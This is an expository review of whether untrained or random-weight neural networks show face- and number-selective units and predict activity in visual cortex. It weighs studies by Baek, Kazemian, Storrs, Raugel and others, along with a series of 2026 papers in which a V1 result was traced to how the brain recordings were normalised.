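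The example network has 465 face units, more than three standard deviations above the average of 250, and ten untrained networks in a later experiment had about 427 each. The average index of the 465 units did not differ significantly from that of 158 monkey neurons (P = 0.077), but the whole distributions did differ in a second test. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, also found that several measures of selectivity gave divergent results for units in a trained network, AlexNet.

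### The same filter at different positions

Baek and colleagues counted each position of a filter as a separate unit because the same filter was selective at some positions and not at others. They found 250 face units across 256 filters, so on average about one of each filter's 169 positions was selective. No filter or group of filters produced significantly more face units than the others.

All 169 units in a map apply the same function to different parts of the image, so if one prefers the face and another does not, the preference depends on where the face falls within the unit's receptive field. For example, a unit near the corner may receive only half of the face and much of the background. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that some random filters detect faces.

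Baek and colleagues also report that single face units kept their preference when the pictures moved, over a range comparable to that of monkey neurons. Moving the image by 16 pixels, the product of AlexNet's strides, shifts the fifth layer's responses by one position, apart from effects at the border. If a unit still prefers faces after this move, its neighbour must have preferred them before the move. Both findings can be true if the neighbour's preference is weaker and falls below the threshold.

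Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, averaged each filter's responses over the whole map, so their rule for selectivity did not depend on position. A filter counted as selective only if it preferred the same kind of picture (pleasant, neutral or unpleasant) in two separate collections. In VGG-16 with random weights, selectivity was low and showed no clear trend across layers. After training on objects, selectivity increased with depth, and more filters met the rule from the fifth layer onwards. Pleasant pictures have less in common visually than faces do, so the stricter rule may not be the only reason for the difference from the face results.

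All of these experiments used convolutional networks. An untrained transformer would be a useful comparison, because units in almost any random network could pass such a lenient test. If the transformer had about as many face units as AlexNet, the count would not be evidence that convolution matters.

### Pictures that the face units prefer

Baek and colleagues also searched for the image that each unit responds to most, using two methods. The first, X-Dream, combines an image generator with a search procedure. The generator turns a list of numbers into a picture, and the search keeps the lists whose pictures produce the strongest responses, changes them at random and repeats this 100 times. The resulting pictures looked like faces, but the face-like detail may come from the generator's training on ImageNet, which makes it tend to turn any arrangement of light and dark into something that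 resembles a photograph.

The second method, reverse correlation, builds an image from a unit's responses without a generator. It presents 2,500 images of bright and dark blobs at random positions, multiplies each image by the unit's response to it and adds up the results. Each later round adds new blobs to the previous sum, for 100 rounds in total. This also produced face-like arrangements for face-selective units.

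Baek and colleagues measured how closely each preferred image resembled a face by correlating it, pixel by pixel, with the 200 faces used to select the units. Face units scored significantly higher than units for the other categories, but in the weakest comparison for reverse correlation, the effect size implies that a face unit scored higher than a unit for another category in only about 58% of pairings, where chance is 50%. The reverse correlation results therefore support the claim that these units prefer a coarse face-like layout, but they are much weaker evidence for a detailed face template.

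### Face detection before and after training

Baek and colleagues then tested whether the face units could be used to detect faces. They trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier, on the network's responses to 40 labelled faces and 40 other labelled pictures, and tested it on new pictures. The 465 face units did about as well as all 43,264 units in the layer and better than equal numbers of units with no category preference. This comparison favours the face units, since the experimenters had chosen them because their responses separate faces from other pictures. Units selective for the other categories detected faces about as accurately, so the face units were not necessary.

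The comparison with trained networks used ten networks for each condition.

| Training | Face units in the ten networks | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | |
| 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces | 2,452 | Lower than untrained |
| All of ImageNet | 3,561 | Lower than untrained |
| ImageNet with face pictures added | 3,585 | Higher than untrained |

All three kinds of training reduced the number of face units. Networks trained with the added faces detected faces better than untrained ones, and networks trained on the images without faces did worse. Baek and colleagues suggest that training on faces sharpens strongly tuned units and removes weakly tuned ones. But the added faces came from the experiment's own picture set, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with those pictures.

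In a similar study, *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) tested networks for closure, the tendency to perceive separate fragments as one complete shape. They measured whether a network's response to a complete triangle is more like its response to three aligned corners than to three misaligned ones. An untrained Inception network showed a weak closure effect. Training on photographs strengthened it, while training on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels left no effect. Training on some kinds of images can therefore remove a property that random weights provide.

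### Number units and shuffled weights

Monkeys and crows have neurons that respond most strongly to a particular number of items. Gwangsu Kim and colleagues at KAIST, the Korean institute where the face study was also done, reported similar units in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021). The group's earlier conference abstract, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), describes the test. The network receives images of 1 to 30 dots in three styles, which vary properties such as dot size, density and total area. A unit counts as number-selective if its response changes with the number of dots (P < 0.01) but shows no significant effect of style or interaction between style and number (P > 0.01 for both). In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 9.58% of units passed, compared with the roughly 1%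 that would pass by chance if no unit had any preference.

Jang and colleagues made this network by shuffling the weights of a trained AlexNet within each layer, so it kept the spread of weights that training had produced and was not untrained in the usual sense. In a companion abstract on face units, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) drew new random weights from the trained network's distribution. The number of face units dropped abruptly when they reduced the spread to 52% of the original. Number tuning in a shuffled network is evidence that the tuning survives without the learned patterns, but not that it arises without learning.

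Later experiments with newly drawn weights avoid this flaw. In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) gave another convolutional network random weights between −0.1 and 0.1, and 12.8% of the units in its last layer passed the test, compared with 9.6% when the same architecture was trained on ImageNet. Units can therefore be number-selective by this test without trained weights. Zorzi and Testolin (2017), in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, had already found that networks could tell numbers of items apart before any learning, and that experience improved this ability.

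Jang and colleagues attribute the tuning to the combined input of units in earlier layers whose responses steadily rise or fall with the number of dots. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit A | 0 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Falling unit B | 13 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| A + B | 13 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| A + 3B | 39 | 42 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
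| 3A + B | 13 | 30 | 40 | 42 | 39 |

The three sums peak at four, two and eight dots. Units that prefer small numbers should therefore receive stronger input from falling units, and the group found this in the shuffled AlexNet. If the two weights have opposite signs, as they often do in a random network, the sum rises or falls across the whole range, so the unit prefers one end of it.

Responses that rise with the number of dots are easy to get, even with the control images. If the total area of the dots stays constant, going from 4 dots to 16 halves each dot's diameter but doubles the total length of the outlines. A unit that responds to edges will therefore respond more to larger numbers of dots without representing number itself.

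### Adding more test images

Zhang and Wu argue that the number units result from using too few images. The original test of the ImageNet-trained network used 16 numbers, three styles and seven images of each combination, or 336 images in all. When Zhang and Wu used more images per combination, the share of number-selective units in the trained network fell from 9.6% to about 2% at 20 images and to zero at 80. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly.

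To count as a number unit, a unit must show a detectable effect of number and no detectable effect of style. Using more images makes both effects easier to detect, so it can either qualify a unit or disqualify it. A share of zero therefore means that no unit responded to number alone, though number may still have affected the responses.

Some units do remain number-selective under the stricter test. Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to classify the number of dots, and 68.4% of its units were number-selective when tested with few images, compared with about 60% when tested with 100 images per combination. The trained network recognised the number in 95.6% of new images of the same kind but only 64.2% when the dot sizes varied 50% more than in training, so even a network with many number-selective units may fail to generalise.

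The dispute is not settled. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) used 600 images of zero to four dots, about 40 per combination, and still found that 10.47% of units were number-selective after training on ImageNet. Zhang and Wu's results suggest that less than 2% of units would be selective at this sample size. The narrower range of numbers might explain part of the difference.

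### Tuning before and after training

Nasr and Nieder also tested their network before any training and found that 16.91% of units were number-selective, more than after training. The average tuning curves looked similar, with responses falling as the number of dots moved away from the preferred one. But the untrained units mostly preferred numbers at the ends of the range, as we would expect from random sums of rising and falling responses. About 33% preferred zero, compared with 20% after training, which is closer to the share in monkeys and crows. The untrained units were also much less consistent, with an average standard error of 0.35 on a response scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 after training.

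If these early units are the basis of a number sense, they should keep their role when a network learns to recognise numbers. Mistry, Strock and colleagues tested this in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (2023), using a network whose four layers model three visual areas and the intraparietal sulcus, a region involved in processing numbers. The network had already learned to recognise objects, so the result is only indirect evidence about networks with random weights. Its accuracy at classifying one to nine dots rose from 13.1% before number training, near the chance level of 11%, to 99.6% afterwards.

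After training, only 2.9% of the number-selective units in the last layer kept their preferred number, while about 80% stopped being selective and 17% switched to another number. Removing the units that had kept their preference did not reduce accuracy, but removing all the others in that layer reduced it substantially. In the trained network, 86% of the last layer's units responded to both the number of dots and the style of the image, so a network can recognise numbers almost perfectly with few units that respond to number alone.

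## Untrained networks as predictors of activity in visual cortex

A count of face units or number units is weak evidence about how closely a network resembles the brain. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, looked for face, body and scene units in 20 untrained networks, using a threshold of about 7×10⁻¹² instead of Baek and colleagues' 0.001, and found none. Some units passed a looser test, but their preferences did not hold consistently for new pictures. Trained networks reliably contained category units, but these were neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions of activity in the brain's face, body and scene areas.

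Predictions of visual cortex activity from untrained networks use all the units of a layer at once, and they support a stronger claim about architecture than any search for single units. In 2025 Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that wide enough convolutional networks with random filters can predict some recordings from visual cortex about as well as a network trained on ImageNet.

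### Fitting a readout to the brain

Most of the recordings come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, or from electrodes in the brains of monkeys. The areas of interest lie along the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects.

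1. Show the same n images to the network and to the brain. Write the network's d responses to each image as a row of a matrix X, and the responses of the m voxels or neurons as a row of a matrix Y.
2. On most of the images, find the weights W that minimise ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².
3. On the remaining images, calculate XW and correlate it with the recorded responses, one voxel or neuron at a time.

The first term in step 2 measures the mismatch, and the second penalises large weights. The penalty matters because d is often larger than n. With 10,000 features and 1,000 images, some W will almost always reproduce every recorded response exactly, including the noise, so only the score on new images shows how well the features predict the responses.

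Noise also limits that score. Researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach, for example from how well some people's responses predict another person's. Scores may be correlations or squared correlations (the share of variance explained), and a model that reaches 70% of the ceiling in correlation reaches 49% of it in variance explained.

When a network with random filters has a fitted readout, the readout is trained on brain recordings, even though the network has not been trained on labelled pictures. Representational similarity analysis does not require a fitted readout, and this difference explains part of the disagreement among the early studies.

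### What earlier comparisons found

*Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) found that a two-layer convolutional network fitted recordings from V2 less well with random weights than with learned ones, and that deeper random networks did not improve the fit. In mice, however, Cadena, Sinz and colleagues (2019) found in *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition* that a network with random weights predicted neurons' responses as well as the same network trained on objects. They suggested that recognising objects may be the wrong training task for a model of the mouse. If so, the tie is evidence about the task, not the power of the architecture.

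In *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, Truzzi and Cusack (2020) used representational similarity analysis to compare networks with human inferior temporal cortex (IT), using 92 images and 15 adults. A random-weight variant of AlexNet matched IT better than the standard trained AlexNet in four of seven layers. Training the variant, with or without labels, made the match worse. Truzzi and Cusack therefore credit architecture with a greater contribution than learned weights.

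Besides random weights, the AlexNet variant had batch normalisation, which rescales the responses of each map, and a first stage of fixed Sobel filters, a classical edge detector that removes colour and raises local contrast. The random layers therefore received edges extracted by a hand-designed filter. Truzzi and Cusack answer that in earlier work an edge detector alone matched IT far less well than AlexNet. But an edge detector followed by several random layers is a different model, and they did not test the variant without its Sobel filters. In the standard AlexNet, training improved the match in every layer except the first.

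In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of training a network from the effect of fitting its features to brain data. They compared nine convolutional networks, from 8 to 201 layers deep, with the IT responses of 24 people to 62 images. To fit a network, they reduced each layer to 100 principal components, calculated from 3,020 other photographs. They then chose non-negative weights for the components to match, as closely as possible, how differently IT responded to each pair of images. They tested the fit on people and images that had been left out of it. The table gives the share of explainable variance, averaged over the nine networks.

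| Weights | Without fitting inside layers | With fitting inside layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.19 or 0.21 | 0.48 |

Storrs and colleagues give the trained, unfitted value as 0.19 in one comparison and 0.21 in another. The columns are less distinct than their labels suggest, because every network, including the unfitted ones, had a fitted weight for each whole layer. The random weights also had the same mean and spread as the trained ones.

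Fitting added about 0.09 to the random networks' scores and 0.27 or more to those of the trained ones. If a fitted combination could turn any set of features into a good model of IT, the random networks should have improved as much. Storrs and colleagues explain the difference by saying that training supplies useful features in the wrong proportions. For example, a network might learn filters for every orientation but devote most of its units to one of them. Reweighting can correct that imbalance, but it cannot supply features that the network lacks. The nine designs differed little after training and fitting, and MobileNet, the best of them at that point, had been the worst with random weights and no fitting. The pattern was similar in V1, though another comparison in that area reversed when the normalisation changed.

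All layers of the untrained networks matched IT about equally well, whereas trained networks matched it best between halfway and three quarters of the way up. Receptive fields widen with depth in both kinds of network, so the peak must come from what the trained layers learned.

All nine networks were convolutional, so the experiment could not show what convolution contributes. Conwell and colleagues (2021) included transformers and MLP-mixers, which exchange information between patches through fully connected layers, in *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*. They found that the absence of convolution made very little difference to the fits. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 models in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the human visual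 system almost equally well when other factors were held constant, and the largest and most consistent differences came from the images used in training. *What can 1.8 billion regressions tell us*, the preprint of the same study, also reports that neither a model's number of parameters nor the effective dimensionality of its responses reliably predicted its score.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) offers a reason for the near tie. Networks with different designs, tasks and training images learn many of the same dimensions, or ways of ordering photographs. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain, as measured by RSA. If those dimensions are learned from photographs, a transformer can learn them as well as a convolutional network can.

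### Random networks with many more channels

Kazemian and colleagues asked whether the designs are still equal before training, in an experiment described in ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*. They built untrained convolutional, transformer and fully connected networks and greatly increased the number of random features in the last layer. They fitted linear readouts to recordings from V4 and IT in macaques and to fMRI responses along the human ventral stream. The fMRI data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed thousands of photographs.

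Widening improved the transformers and fully connected networks a little and the convolutional networks far more. Some of the convolutional networks rivalled a trained AlexNet at predicting activity in monkey IT. In humans, the best untrained convolutional networks approached AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its performance in the higher ventral areas. Transformers and fully connected networks with as many features were substantially weaker throughout.

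Kazemian and colleagues credit two changes that the convolutional networks make to the shape of their responses. Pooling shrinks the spatial grid, and each later layer has more channels, or maps. Suppose an early layer has 64 maps of 56 by 56 units and a late one has 4,096 maps of 7 by 7. Both contain 200,704 numbers. The early layer measures 64 local properties of the image at 3,136 places, while the late layer measures 4,096 properties of larger regions at only 49 places. (The sizes are invented, but the exchange of places for properties is the one in the study.)

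They also removed parts of the convolutional design. Without the ReLUs, performance fell sharply and widening no longer helped. When they permuted the pixels, so that each filter sampled scattered points instead of a compact patch, performance also fell and the benefit of widening shrank. Both manipulations left the number of parameters about the same. A smaller number of principal components kept most of the very wide layers' predictive power, so the readout did not require every feature individually.

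The result in humans resembles that of Farahat (2025), whose doctoral thesis reports that sufficiently complex random convolutional networks predict early visual cortex well but late visual cortex poorly. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021), a trained ResNet-50 was also a much more accurate model of the brain's face, body and place areas than the same network with random weights.

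### Why width helps some designs more than others

Some algebra makes the role of width clearer. The fitted prediction for a new image x equals

ŷ(x) = Σ aᵢ · k(x, xᵢ), where k(x, xᵢ) = φ(x) · φ(xᵢ).

Here φ(x) is the list of the network's responses to x, the xᵢ are the images used in the fit, and the aᵢ are fitted coefficients. The readout compares the new image with each xᵢ and combines the results. As the last layer gains random filters, k averages over more of them and, apart from its overall scale, settles at a fixed value for any two images. A wide random network is then a fixed measure of how similar two images are, and the prediction succeeds if voxels tend to respond similarly to images that are similar by this measure.

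For fully connected layers with Gaussian weights and ReLUs, the rule depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, so two pictures count as similar only if they overlap pixel by pixel. Cheng and colleagues used this formula for random image generators. The rows below show how a convolutional layer with pooling differs. The filter (2, −1) moves along a row that wraps around, each response passes through a ReLU, and pooling adds up the results.

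| Row of pixels | Overlap with the top row | Pooled response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 | 4 |

The middle row contains the same bar as the top row, four places to the right. In a wide, fully connected network, the middle and bottom rows are equally similar to the top row, because neither overlaps with it and both have the same norm. Every convolutional filter, whatever its weights, gives the same pooled response to the two bars, and many filters give a different response to the broken pattern in the bottom row. Real networks pool over smaller windows, so they tolerate only smaller shifts and keep some information about position, as retinotopic cortex does.

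The same reasoning accounts for both ablations. If every step of a network is linear, each feature in the last layer is a weighted sum of values from the layer below. Beyond a certain number of features, the readout can already compute any new one from the existing ones, so widening the layer stops helping. When the pixels are scattered, a shifted object no longer produces the same patch at a new position, and the filters have no recurring local pattern to respond to. An untrained transformer falls in between, because it can recognise the same patch in two places but a shift of a few pixels may leave little overlap within the patches. This plausibly explains its lower scores, though Kazemian and colleagues' experiments did not isolate the effect.

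### Training a transformer towards the brain

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues at Meta (2025) conducted a comparable study of transformers in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels, varying its size, the length of training and the kind of image. They fitted readouts to fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset and to magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields at a fine time scale.

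With random weights, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had a mean correlation of 0.03 with the fMRI responses. Training on 1.7 billion images raised this to 0.09, so the untrained model explained about a ninth as much variance as the trained one. The averages are low because they include many voxels that are hard to predict, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The model reached half of its final score after about 2% of training.

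Size made a smaller difference than training did.

| Model | Parameters | Mean correlation after training |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Giant has about 50 times as many parameters as Small, and its correlation was 0.011 higher, whereas training the largest model added 0.06. The largest model's final score of 0.09 is below Small's, so the two sets of figures are probably not on quite the same scale. The extra parameters helped mainly in higher areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, and little in V1 and V2.

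To test whether the kind of training image matters, Raugel and colleagues trained the Large model on 10 million ordinary photographs, 10 million satellite pictures or 10 million microscope images of cells. Training raised the scores in all three cases, but photographs raised them most, even in V1. The features that satellite pictures and cells share with everyday scenes are apparently enough for a partial match. The advantage of photographs fits Conwell and colleagues' finding that training images account for the largest differences between models.

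Training also aligned the transformer's layers with the visual hierarchy, which depth alone had not done. In the trained model, early layers best predicted early areas and early responses, and later layers best predicted later ones. The correlation between a layer's depth and the timing of the MEG response it predicted best was 0.96. Before training, this correlation was negative, as was the corresponding correlation for brain areas, so the deepest layers tended to best predict the fastest, lowest-level responses.

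Early visual areas reached half of their final score sooner than prefrontal areas. Raugel and colleagues compare this with the slow maturation of the human cortex, since the areas that took longest also expand most between infancy and adulthood (correlation 0.88). Across their 15 regions, the time to reach half of the final score also correlated with thickness, myelin and speed of response. Several properties of the cortex change together from the back of the brain to the front, so these correlations cannot show which of them, if any, is related to learning in the model.

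The study included no convolutional networks, so it does not show how much of the low starting score comes from the missing constraints. Combined with the results of Kazemian and Conwell, it suggests that the advantage of convolution is large before training and mostly disappears after it.

### What a fitted prediction can show

A readout can find a good combination among thousands of random features, just as the classifier of Saxe and colleagues did with random filters. If the prediction holds for new images, the features contain the information that drives the voxel, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Accurate prediction does not show that any unit in the network behaves like a neuron, or that the cortex computes its response by the same steps. Conwell and colleagues found that many models with clearly different internal representations reached similarly high scores, and concluded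 that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible.

The flexibility of the readout is a stronger objection to the comparison with AlexNet than to the comparison among untrained designs. Kazemian and colleagues gave transformers and fully connected networks the same kind of readout and the same number of features, and these did worse than the convolutional network, so flexibility cannot explain the advantage of the convolutional design. It can help to explain why a random network comes close to a trained one, because fitting the readout partly substitutes for training.

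Kazemian and colleagues also fitted a classifier to the untrained convolutional network that best predicted brain activity, and tested it on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. It performed far worse than a classifier fitted to the trained AlexNet, so much of what the readout predicted in the cortex must be something other than scene category.

By 2025 AlexNet was thirteen years old and a modest standard. Storrs and colleagues found that, after training and fitting, AlexNet was not reliably worse than their eight other networks, but they used only 62 images. Larger tests do find differences between models. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, AlexNet predicted the lower visual areas better than a trained vision transformer did, and the transformer predicted the higher areas better, with differences of at most 10 percentage points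 of explained variance. On synthetic images unlike those used in the fit, the transformer was ahead in both, by up to 25 points. An untrained network that reaches 70% of AlexNet's score in the higher areas is therefore even further behind current models. A test on unfamiliar kinds of images would also be harder for a random network with a flexible readout, because the readout could rely less on similarities to the images it was fitted to.

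Bonner argues that if massive training data were the crucial factor, changes to the architecture alone could not produce brain-like systems. His results count against the view that all similarity to the cortex comes from training. They are weaker evidence about the higher areas, where the untrained networks fell furthest short and where, as ScienceBlog notes, meaning and feedback from other areas probably matter more. Kazemian and colleagues suggest that development might prune and refine an initial surplus of random features in the cortex. In their commentary on the study, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) conclude cautiously that structure alone can help to explain the alignment.

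An architecture can carry information from the brain when brain recordings are used to choose it. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search that kept the convolutional designs whose random-weight versions best matched brain recordings. The selected networks matched the recordings better than trained classifiers did, both with fitted readouts and with RSA. Their weights were random, but the search had used the recordings to select filter sizes and connections, much as a fitting procedure selects weights.

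Small amounts of learning may narrow the remaining gap. Passi (2025) trained a convolutional network on a relatively small set of images with a local learning rule that uses no labels. This strongly improved the network's predictions of fMRI responses. Freezing the first half of its layers afterwards had little effect on how well it learned to classify images.

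## A result in primary visual cortex that reversed with the normalisation

Kazemian and colleagues found untrained networks that came close to a trained one. Leutenegger's *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1* (April 2026) went further and reported that a small convolutional network matched activity in V1 better with random weights than after training. If that were right, learning to recognise objects would make a network's first layer less like early visual cortex. Leutenegger, an independent researcher, returned to the result in three more papers that year, and the last traced it to the scaling of the brain recordings.

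### The untrained network ahead

The April paper compares five versions of a network with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. One version kept its random weights. The other four learned to classify 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, each under a different learning rule. Backpropagation was the standard rule, and the other three were meant to be closer to what neurons could do. Feedback alignment sends the error signal back through fixed random weights. Predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) change the convolutional weights using only local signals.

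The brain recordings came from THINGS, a dataset in which three people viewed photographs of objects in an fMRI scanner. Leutenegger used 720 of the images, which each person had seen once. Averaging each map of the first convolutional layer gave 32 numbers per image. The correlation distance between two images was 1 minus the correlation between their lists of numbers. Leutenegger then used RSA to compare these distances with those between voxel patterns in V1.

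| Weights | Match with V1 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.053 | 10.0% |
| STDP | 0.027 | 57.4% |
| Backpropagation | 0.022 | 75.0% |
| Predictive coding | 0.012 | 56.7% |
| Feedback alignment | 0.009 | 38.8% |

These figures are from the current version of the paper. The first version reported a tie between the random weights and backpropagation, and the second put the random weights ahead by 0.076 to 0.034. The second version compared the networks with the average of the three people's distances, which is less noisy than one person's. The current version compares them with each person separately. It also leaves out pairs of images from the same run (an uninterrupted stretch of scanning), because two of the three people saw the images in the same order.

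All the scores are low, partly because a single viewing of each image gives a noisy recording. The distances from two people predicted those of the third with a correlation of 0.051, so the untrained network did about as well as other human brains. Leutenegger concluded that local connections, ReLUs and pooling produce most of the match with V1. The untrained network's best match with V1, 0.102, fits this conclusion poorly because it came from the first fully connected layer, which has neither local connections nor pooling of its own, though it takes its input from layers that have both.

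### A difference between learning rules that came from a bug

*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, May 2026) tracked the match with V1 during training. After one pass through the training images, the score under backpropagation fell from 0.102 to 0.011. The scores under predictive coding and STDP fell by only 25% and 31%. Leutenegger argued that sending an error signal through the whole network erodes V1-like structure, while local rules mostly preserve it.

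The difference between the rules came from a programming error. Batch normalisation rescales responses by the mean and spread of the current batch of images in training, but by averages stored during training when the network is tested. In the code for predictive coding and STDP, the command to switch to testing mode had no effect. Those two networks therefore rescaled every batch of THINGS images by its own statistics, which removed the shifts in response that lowered the other networks' scores.

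Leutenegger published a correction in August. In the corrected results, the V1 score fell over training by 0.040 under predictive coding, 0.031 under backpropagation and 0.018 under STDP. Predictive coding had changed the first layer's weights by only about 2%, so the drop under that rule probably comes from the stored averages and not from new filters, though Leutenegger did not test this. In the correction, Leutenegger still claimed that training worsens the match under every rule, but withdrew that too in a later note, because the trained network scores higher than the untrained one when each unit's responses are standardised.

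### Image size and a single brightness number

The networks were trained on images 32 pixels wide, but the April and May comparisons used images 224 pixels wide. A 3×3 filter covers about 9% of the width of the smaller images and 1.3% of the width of the larger ones. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) therefore tested the same networks on the THINGS images at six sizes.

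| Image width | Untrained | Trained by backpropagation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 0.045 | 0.046 | −0.001 |
| 224 pixels | 0.053 | 0.023 | +0.030 |

At the training size the advantage of the untrained network disappears. It grows steadily with image size, mostly because the trained network gets worse. This is not because trained filters work badly at a scale they did not learn, since a ResNet-50 and a Swin-Tiny transformer, both trained on 224-pixel images, also matched V1 better at low resolution. The extra detail in larger images is not responsible either. When Leutenegger shrank the images to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the difference at 224 pixels was +0.035.

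Another possible cause of the untrained network's lead was its batch normalisation, which had not processed any images and so left the responses unchanged. Leutenegger gave it realistic averages from 50 batches of images without changing any weights. With averages from 224-pixel images, the untrained network still led by 0.022 to 0.027 at that size.

In the August paper, Leutenegger also replaced the network with one number per image, its average brightness, and used the difference in brightness as the distance between two images. This scored 0.054 against V1, about the same as the untrained network. Statistically removing brightness from both the network's and the brain's distances halved the untrained network's score, to 0.026, and reduced its lead from 0.030 to 0.017. A high score in this comparison therefore does not require anything like the edge-selective cells of V1.

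### The same comparison done in 28 ways

None of these experiments explained why the untrained network was ahead. In November, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) varied the analysis, combining four ways of scaling the network's units, three distance measures and three ways of scaling the voxels. Of the 36 combinations, 28 are mathematically distinct.

Leutenegger ran all of them on THINGS and on the 515 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset that all eight participants saw three times. In the table, an analysis favours a network if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

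| Dataset | Favours untrained | Favours trained | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Natural Scenes Dataset, standard normalisation | 0 | 13 | 15 |

The 28 analyses share the same images and networks, so their results are not independent, but the counts do show that the April result depended on one of several reasonable analyses. That analysis was the only one in which the difference grew strongly with image size. With each unit standardised to the same mean and spread, the growth in the difference from 32 to 224 pixels fell from 0.031 to 0.002, and the trained network was ahead by 0.011 at the larger size.

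Leutenegger then tested six standard architectures in the Natural Scenes Dataset, comparing versions trained on ImageNet with versions with random weights. With the dataset's standard normalisation and the same distance measure as in April, the trained version matched V1 better in all six. The difference was 0.005 to 0.018 for the five convolutional networks and 0.057 for the vision transformer. Training made the largest difference in the design with the fewest built-in constraints, though one transformer is weak evidence for a general rule.

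### How an average profile changes the distances

Some voxels respond strongly to almost any picture and others weakly, so every response pattern contains the same average profile. Correlation distance ignores a pattern's overall level but not this profile. In the invented four-voxel example below, images A and B drive the area strongly and image C drives it weakly.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 |
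|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the session | 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Image A | 18 | 14 | 6 | 2 |
| Image B | 14 | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Image C | 13 | 9 | 11 | 7 |

Subtracting the session average leaves (2, −2, 2, −2) for A, (−2, 2, −2, 2) for B and (−3, −7, 7, 3) for C. The correlation distances before and after are:

| Pair | Average left in | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 | 2.00 |
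| A and C | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| B and C | 0.86 | 1.37 |

A and B differ from the average in exactly opposite ways, so after the subtraction they are as far apart as two patterns can be. Without the subtraction, they are the most similar pair, because both show the profile at full strength. The gap between the strong and weak voxels is 12 in A and B but only 2 in C. The distances then mostly reflect how strongly each image drives the response, and only slightly what distinguishes A from B.

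Leutenegger measured this effect with the amplitude g of each image, the cosine between its pattern and the average pattern. If amplitude were all that mattered, the distance between images i and j would rank pairs in the same order as

2 − gᵢ − gⱼ.

In the Natural Scenes Dataset, the rank correlation between this quantity and the actual V1 distances was 0.88 when the average profile was left in and 0.07 after the standard normalisation. In THINGS the two values were 0.71 and 0.02.

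The untrained network's lead follows the same pattern. The next table shows the untrained network's score minus that of the network trained by backpropagation, using single viewings of each image.

| Normalisation of each voxel | THINGS | Natural Scenes Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.100 | +0.116 |
| Over all trials of the experiment | +0.030 | −0.012 |
| Within each scanning session | +0.005 | −0.012 |

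The April paper had normalised over all trials, but the 720 THINGS images all came from a single session out of 12, and the average response in that session differed from the average over all 12. This difference remained in every pattern as a shared profile. The Natural Scenes Dataset photographs are spread over 30 sessions, so normalising over all trials leaves almost no shared profile.

The +0.116 is the strongest evidence for this explanation. Leutenegger predicted that the untrained network would take the lead in the Natural Scenes Dataset if the profile was not removed, and recorded the prediction before downloading the unnormalised data. The prediction held in all eight people.

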